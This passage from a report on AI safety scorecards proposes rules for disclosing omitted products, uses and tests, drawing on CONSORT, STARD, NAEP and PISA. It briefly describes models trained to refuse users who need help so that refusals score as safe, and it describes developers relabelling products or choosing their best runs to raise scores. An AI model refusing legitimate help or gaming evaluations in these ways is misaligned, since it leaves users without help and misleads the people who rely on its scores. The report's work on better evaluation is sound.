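Publishers and evaluators can only test models they have access to. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported on 25 September that UK AISI would not get access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched three days earlier. The institute has typically tested models before their release. Citing Politico, Kelly wrote that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as standard policy for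 new frontier models.

It was the second such episode that month for Anthropic, which had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. UK AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

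The US government seems to have changed its position within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that American developers could again give the institute early access. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. But he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the announcement doesn't show whether the institute had received Opus 5.5, the two GPT-6 models or Mythos 5.1. Narayan also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement lasting.

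This episode is weak evidence that developers withhold models to protect their scores. The White House reportedly made the request concerning Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, and UK AISI doesn't grade companies. But the episode does show that a result can be missing for reasons that neither the evaluator nor the company controls. If a scorecard gives credit for outside testing, a company could lose points for complying with its own government. If the publisher ignored every missing test, a company that expected a bad result would have a reason to refuse access. The publisher has to find out why a result is missing, but even UK AISI reportedly didn't get a reason in the case of Mythos 5.1.

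### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

The strongest evidence for exclusion rules concerns patients who needed treatment. A patient in cardiogenic shock may die if a doctor turns them away, but a developer that decides not to offer a companion app to teenagers may prevent harm. If a scorecard counts conversations with teenagers and the developer of an unsafe app responds by closing it to them, the scorecard has probably done some good.

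Whether avoidance helps depends on what users do instead. Teenagers who lose access to one app might talk to a friend, or they might move to an app with weaker safeguards. The developer's score could rise in either case. To find out which happened, researchers would have to follow everyone who would have used the product, as Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery.

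In some settings, the comparison with hospitals is closer. Suppose a developer's model gives reliable medical information in Khmer but makes more mistakes than in English. If the developer withdraws Khmer to protect its score, people with no other source of information in their own language lose a useful one. The case for excluding such a setting from the ranking resembles New York's case for excluding patients in shock.

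A developer can also appear to avoid a hard setting while still serving it. For example, it can declare a chatbot "adults only" without checking anyone's age. If the scorecard then drops its tests for teenage users, the score may improve while the same teenagers keep using the chatbot. This is more like relabelling pupils than turning away patients, because the developer still serves the same users. The publisher should keep testing that setting until there is good evidence that teenagers have stopped using the product.

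A developer can't turn away the cases in a fixed test, but it can train its model to refuse them. Refusing a user who needs help is like turning away a patient, and a scorecard that counts every refusal as safe rewards developers for this.

It is also unclear how much pressure AI scorecards put on developers. New York published death rates under surgeons' names, and a few bad results could damage a surgeon's career. An AI company with a poor safety grade may lose little business, in which case it has less reason to abandon a profitable but difficult market. But changing a label or choosing the best of several test results costs much less than leaving a market, so even weak pressure might lead companies to do either.

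## How should a scorecard report what it left out?

A developer can relabel a product or submit the best of several versions partly because readers don't see what the score leaves out. Publishers can make both tactics less rewarding by printing the omissions beside the score. Researchers in medicine and education already follow rules for reporting omissions, and some of those rules limit how much can be missing. Publishers of AI scorecards have much less guidance.

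### Flow diagrams in clinical trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to treatments by chance. The CONSORT guideline sets out what they should report. Its latest version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial.

The diagram from CONSORT (2026) has boxes for each stage of a trial. At enrolment, researchers report how many people they excluded, divided into those who didn't meet the criteria, those who declined and those left out for other reasons. For each treatment group, they report the number assigned, the number who received the treatment, the number lost during follow-up, with reasons, and the number analysed. Readers can then check that the figures add up.

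The CONSORT (2025) checklist also requires researchers to define who is included in each analysis and explain how they handled missing data. They must separate additional analyses they planned in advance from those they thought of later.

CONSORT sets no maximum for losses, so a trial that loses half its patients can still comply with every item. The doctors and journal editors who read trial reports can judge what such a loss means, but many buyers who rely on AI scorecards can't. Those buyers need a limit on how much a scorecard can leave out, as well as a count of what it left out.

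### Unclear results in diagnostic studies

STARD is a similar guideline for studies of how accurately a test detects a disease. Researchers must say how they handled *indeterminate* results, which are neither positive nor negative. For example, a needle biopsy might pick up no cells. The EQUATOR Network's explanation of this rule, *15. Indeterminate results*, notes that some studies have reported rates of up to 40%.

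Suppose 100 patients have appendicitis, and a scan detects it in 72, misses it in 8 and is unclear in 20. The detection rate is 90% if the unclear scans are dropped and 72% if they are counted as misses. In an example from the EQUATOR Network, researchers took the stricter approach and treated unclear results in patients with appendicitis as negative.

STARD sets no limit on unclear results and doesn't prescribe a method for handling them, so researchers could report either 90% or 72% as long as they explained how they got it. A scorecard that compares companies also needs to use one method for all of them.

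*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends these rules to AI. A completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, has one item for indeterminate results and another for missing data. Beside each item, the researchers enter where their paper addresses it. Anyone reporting on Google's eye-scan software under these rules would have to explain what happened to the images it rejected. The rules cover only medical diagnosis, but a chatbot scorecard could adopt both items almost unchanged.

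### Inclusion goals in American school tests

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the United States. Whether sampled pupils with disabilities or limited English took the test used to depend on state and local policies, and exclusion rates varied widely. *NAEP Board Curbs Special Ed. and ELL Exclusions* (Sawchuk, 2010) reports that NAEP's governing board responded by setting goals for each state to include at least 95% of all sampled pupils and at least 85% of those with disabilities or limited English.

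A state that misses an inclusion goal keeps its score, but NAEP notes the shortfall in its reports. The Florida Department of Education's *Policies for Students with Disabilities & English Language Learners* quotes the board's rule that reports must "prominently" designate samples with inclusion rates below 95%.

Stuart Kerachsky, acting head of the federal statistics agency that runs NAEP, objected that the goals had no statistical basis and that a flag would cast doubt on a state's results without cause. He also pointed out that NAEP already published exclusion rates in tables at the back of its reports. David Driscoll, the board's chairman, replied that he didn't want to put them "in the back of the report where no one will see them".

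Kerachsky was right that 95% is a convention. But Peggy Carr, another official at the agency, told the board that changes in exclusion rates had a moderate and mostly significant relationship with changes in scores, although the rates themselves had no such relationship with the scores. A scorecard should therefore show how a company's coverage has changed since the last edition, so that readers can be especially suspicious of a score that rose while coverage fell.

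Exclusions fell after the board set its goals. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Evolution of Inclusion in NAEP*, state exclusion rates ranged from 1% to 11% in 2009, but no state exceeded 4% in 2017. The number of states that excluded more than 15% of pupils with limited English fell from 31 to 7. Education Week (2011) reported that 40 states and the District of Columbia met the 95% goal in reading the year after the board set its goals, but far fewer met the 85% goal.

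The board is assessing its own policy, and it attributes much of the improvement to accommodations such as extra time. Still, the flags may have encouraged states to use those accommodations. States have to take part in NAEP's reading and maths tests, so they couldn't avoid a flag by withdrawing, but an AI developer could respond to a flag by refusing to cooperate.

NAEP publishes exclusion rates both as a share of all pupils and as a share of particular groups, because the two can differ widely. In fourth-grade reading in 2009, Maryland excluded 11% of all pupils because of disability or limited English, but 52% of pupils with limited English. An AI scorecard could likewise have high coverage overall but almost none in a hard deployment setting.

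NCES, the statistics agency that runs NAEP, has also considered estimating the missing results. It asked a panel whether it should publish scores that account for excluded pupils, as NISS's *Full Population Estimates for NAEP* (2009) reports, and has explored what those scores might have been. Such estimates depend on assumptions about pupils who never took the test, so they should appear beside the observed scores and not replace them.

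### PISA's limit and how the OECD enforces it

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Its *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) distinguish the "desired" population, which PISA aims to describe, from the "defined" population that remains after exclusions. The defined population must be at least 95% of the desired one. The standards also limit each kind of exclusion, such as 0.5% for schools that are too remote or too small to test.

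A group of technical experts reviews each participant's data and recommends what to do when it misses a standard. These are some of the decisions from the 2025 round:

| Place | Pupils excluded | Treatment by the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 7.9% | Included in full |
| Spain | 7.9% | Included, with a note about exclusions |
| Murcia, a Spanish region | 12.7% | Included, with a note about probable overestimation |
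| Catalonia, a Spanish region | 23.2% | No separate result |

Exceeding a 5% limit on exclusions often has little effect. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* says that about a quarter of participants exceeded it. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* puts an asterisk beside only six countries, for missing one or more sampling standards. Spain has no asterisk, so readers can't assume that a country without one stayed within the limit.

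The note on Spain in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026) is more informative than an asterisk. The OECD gives the exclusion rates, names the two regions responsible for much of their increase, and says that high exclusions most likely raise results. It still considers Spain's national result comparable with those of other countries.

Schools in Catalonia excluded 591 of the 2,545 pupils sampled for PISA. Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026) gives the reasons: 493 had a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, 92 had insufficient command of the language and six had a physical disability. Nobody validated the schools' decisions before the test.

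Spain's education ministry nevertheless published Catalonia's results in its own report, separately from the other regions and with a warning against comparisons. Catalonia scored 502 in science, against 477 for Spain. That lead would disappear if the excluded pupils would have averaged about 108 points less than those tested (25 ÷ 0.232 ≈ 108). This rough calculation ignores exclusions elsewhere in Spain. A 108-point gap would be large, since the gap between the most and least advantaged quarters of Spanish pupils is 71 points, but it is possible given why most of the pupils were excluded. The published figures therefore aren't enough to show whether Catalonia did better than the rest of Spain.

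Reasons for exclusions can also show who needs to fix the problem. Denmark excluded 11% of its pupils from the 2022 round of PISA. Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026) explains that more Danish pupils had a dyslexia diagnosis and that PISA couldn't accommodate the electronic reading aids they used. The test's designers could fix the reading-aid problem, whereas Catalonia needed someone to check its schools' exclusion decisions.

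Even a detailed account can confuse readers if its categories are inconsistent. The Scottish Government's technical annex gives the official exclusion rate of 7.9% but also lists "within-school exclusions" amounting to 16.0% of sampled pupils. The larger figure is unweighted and includes pupils who had moved to another school (6.3%) or were ineligible for unknown reasons (4.4%). Pupils with additional support needs make up only a third of the 16.0%, although the main text says most excluded pupils had such needs. A scorecard should define "omitted" once and make every table add up to the same total.

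The annex also describes how officials used school records to learn about pupils who weren't tested. They compared the pupils who took the test with the full eligible sample and found that the test-takers had slightly higher earlier attainment. Of the test-takers, 14% were eligible for free school meals, compared with 16% of the full sample. An AI publisher could similarly compare tested and untested products, for example by complaints per million users.

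### Do readers notice the warnings?

Some evidence suggests that journalists and politicians repeat these warnings, but they usually put the result first. The United States had an asterisk because too few schools had responded fully, and the OECD couldn't say whether the country's scores were too high or too low. The education news site Chalkbeat (2026) explained this clearly in its article, but its headline was about the country gaining on others. A New Zealand National Party statement (2026) reported encouraging results before the education minister, Erica Stanford, advised some caution because New Zealand had missed the participation requirements.

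A warning in the headline may not prevent a comparison either. The headline of Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) called Catalonia's sample invalid but also said the region ranked above the Spanish and OECD averages.

These examples show what people wrote rather than what readers remembered, but they suggest that people are more likely to repeat a warning along with a score if the warning is short and close to the score. The OECD puts its caution on the results dashboard, where a journalist looking up a figure will see it. An explanation in words is also easier to repeat than an asterisk, particularly if it states whether the score is probably too high or too low.

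### Risk–coverage curves

Machine-learning researchers use a *risk–coverage curve* to compare systems that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. It plots the error rate among the cases a system answers (the risk) against the share of cases it answers (the coverage). Researchers sort the cases by the system's confidence and calculate the error rate for the most confident ones. They then recalculate it as they add less certain cases, until they have included them all. The error rate usually rises as coverage increases.

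Here are the error rates of two invented models on the same 1,000 cases:

| Coverage | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 2% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% |
| 100% | 12% | 6% |

If M's developer publishes its result at 50% coverage and N's developer publishes at 100%, readers see scores of 99% and 94%. M appears five points better only because its developer left out the harder half of the cases. N does at least as well as M at every level of coverage, and makes half as many errors on the full set.

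The publisher of a safety scorecard could draw a similar curve if it tested the omitted cases but left them out of the headline score. It would have to order the cases before seeing the results, for example by conversation length. Otherwise, it could put all the failures at the end and make any model look perfect at low coverage. It should also count a refused dangerous request as an answered case. If the publisher hasn't tested the omitted cases, it has only one point on the curve and should print the coverage at that point.

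### What AI guidance asks for

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what an attacker could obtain by getting past the safeguards, and the later results show whether the safeguards work.

The researchers illustrate this with four models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with less than 15%. A scorecard based only on knowledge would have rated the two models about equally, while one based only on compliance would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. The researchers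 couldn't test versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal.

This proposal would fill one important gap, but it doesn't require developers to count or explain omitted cases. A developer could publish both sets of results for its flagship in English and say nothing about its other products or languages.

NIST's 2026 documents, the STREAM reporting standard and Audit Cards can help readers understand a test that took place, but none of them requires a scorecard's publisher to account for the products and settings it never tested. NIST's documents cover benchmark evaluations, STREAM covers developers' reports of tests for chemical and biological dangers, and Audit Cards cover the context of an evaluation, such as who carried it out.

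Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk*, which scores the reliability of benchmarks, already reports one form of coverage. It prints "100% observed" above a grid of 26 subjects and seven items, meaning that every cell has a result. That figure doesn't show how much of the wider world the grid represents, so a scorecard would need to state that as well as the share of cells filled.

### A specimen disclosure

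The table below is a disclosure for an invented company. It uses the example from the beginning, in which a publisher planned 1,000 cases and counted 620.

| Entry | What the scorecard prints |
|---|---|
| Result | 95% of counted cases safe (589 of 620) |
| Coverage | 62% of planned cases (620 of 1,000); previous edition 81% |
| Overall grade | None, because coverage is below the 80% minimum |
| Worst-case bounds | 58.9% to 96.9% |
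| Likely direction of error | Probably too high, because long conversations went worse in a pilot test |
| Omitted products | 200 cases: a homework assistant launched after the 1 February cut-off |
| Omitted uses | 120 cases: all conversations of more than 50 turns |
| Omitted harms | None of the planned cases |
| Omitted test items | None |
| Omitted runs | 60 cases: 35 failures of the publisher's connection, 25 with no known cause |
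| Outside the plan | All languages except English; all privacy harms |
| Disputed cases | 20, included in the result; without them, 96.8% (581 of 600) |
| Rules | Published on 10 January, before testing; not changed since |
| Change log | 20 March: published at 94.7%. 14 April: two replies regraded as safe after a complaint, raising the result to 95.0%; a recheck of 100 replies marked safe found no errors |

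The result, coverage and grade should appear together wherever the scorecard does, including in the image a company might post online. The other entries can go on a linked page. The publisher should keep one list, for the whole scorecard, of the companies it chose not to rate, because they don't fit in any one company's entry.

Leaving the homework assistant and long conversations out of the plan would have raised this publisher's coverage to 91% (620 of 680). PISA's distinction between desired and defined populations helps address this problem. The publisher should base its plan on a list of the company's public products and their main uses, even if it can't test everything on the list. The "outside the plan" entry is for gaps that the publisher can't express as a number of cases.

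For each disputed case, the publisher could record the same details as Wang and colleagues' AI auditor: the type of fault, its severity, the evidence, why it matters and a suggested repair. The publisher can then tell readers how much the disputed cases affect the score without settling every dispute first.

The change log needs dates, as the Catalan case shows. Ara's *The Spanish government warned a year ago that too many Catalan students* (2026) reports that Spain's education ministry knew of the OECD's doubts in April 2025, but the public learned of the problem only in July 2026. A publisher that suspects a serious error should log the suspicion when it arises, even if the score hasn't changed yet. The OECD similarly warns that it may need to adjust PISA results as new evidence emerges.

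### When coverage is too low for a grade

PISA already sets a minimum coverage for its questionnaire data. If an analysis represents less than 75% of the target population, the OECD must flag the result or replace it with a code for missing data. More than 40% of American pupils who took the 2025 test didn't complete the questionnaire, and Chalkbeat reports that US results weren't available by race or family poverty.

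A scorecard can base its minimum coverage on the width of its grades. Suppose the invented publisher has five grades, each covering 20 points. At 80% coverage, the worst-case bounds are 20 points apart, so omitted cases can't move a company by more than one grade. At 62%, the bounds run from 58.9% to 96.9% and span three grades. Narrower grades require higher coverage, so 5-point grades would require 95%.

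A minimum for overall coverage isn't enough. Self-harm queries are so rare that a scorecard weighted by use could omit them all and still show 99.95% coverage. Each hard deployment setting that matters should have its own minimum, as NAEP does for pupils with disabilities or limited English. If a company's coverage of a setting falls below that minimum, the publisher should print "not adequately tested" for that setting beside the main result.

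A high minimum could leave a scorecard with very few grades. According to Kerachsky, only three American states would have met NAEP's goals based on 2009 figures. A publisher could start with a lower minimum and announce a date for raising it, which would give companies time to provide access.

The bounds can also stop a company from avoiding a bad grade by withholding information. If only 186 of the 620 counted cases were safe, the full score couldn't exceed 56.6% even if all 380 omitted cases were safe. The publisher could then print "no higher than the middle grade" and state that the company had refused access.

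A publisher can withhold an inadequate result, as the OECD did with Catalonia's, or print it separately, as Spain did. Printing it lets readers make comparisons that the evidence doesn't support, as the Catalan headline shows. But withholding a poor safety result could leave users unaware of a real danger. An AI publisher should usually print the result with its bounds and leave the company out of the ranking.

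### Too much detail for readers

Most people who look at a grade won't read fourteen entries. They need only the result, coverage and grade, which fit on one line: "95% of counted cases safe; 62% covered; no overall grade." Researchers, journalists and rival companies can check the rest and tell others if something is wrong.

People can also learn to ignore warnings if they see too many. If every company has a flag, the flag doesn't help buyers choose. A coverage figure avoids some of this problem because it distinguishes a company with 78% coverage from one with 30%. Publishers should test the wording on actual buyers, since the PISA examples don't show whether people understand a coverage figure or mistake it for a second safety score.

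### Confidential products

Companies may object that a list of omissions would reveal products they haven't announced. A scorecard normally describes products that people can already use, so the list wouldn't need to include unannounced ones. Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case, because they can be risky before release. The publisher could state that its score doesn't cover internal use, which wouldn't reveal anything about a particular model.

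Usage figures are more sensitive, since a competitor could learn how popular a product is. A company could give the publisher a range, such as 10% to 25% of its users, or let an outside auditor confirm the coverage calculation. Readers would have less precise information but could still tell whether the missing product was important. If the company refused both options, the publisher could report coverage by number of cases and say that it didn't know the share of use.

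### Secret test questions

Publishers keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them and attackers can't copy dangerous prompts. A scorecard can still give counts and broad reasons for what it left out, because these reveal very little about the questions. For example, knowing that sixty runs failed doesn't help anyone pass the test. If reporting a small category could reveal more, the publisher can merge it with another and let an auditor see the details.

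The publisher can also prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. Before testing, it can publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file containing the questions and exclusion rules. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. An auditor who later receives the file can calculate the hash again and check that it matches the published one. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed, so the auditor still has to check that the publisher followed the rules in it.
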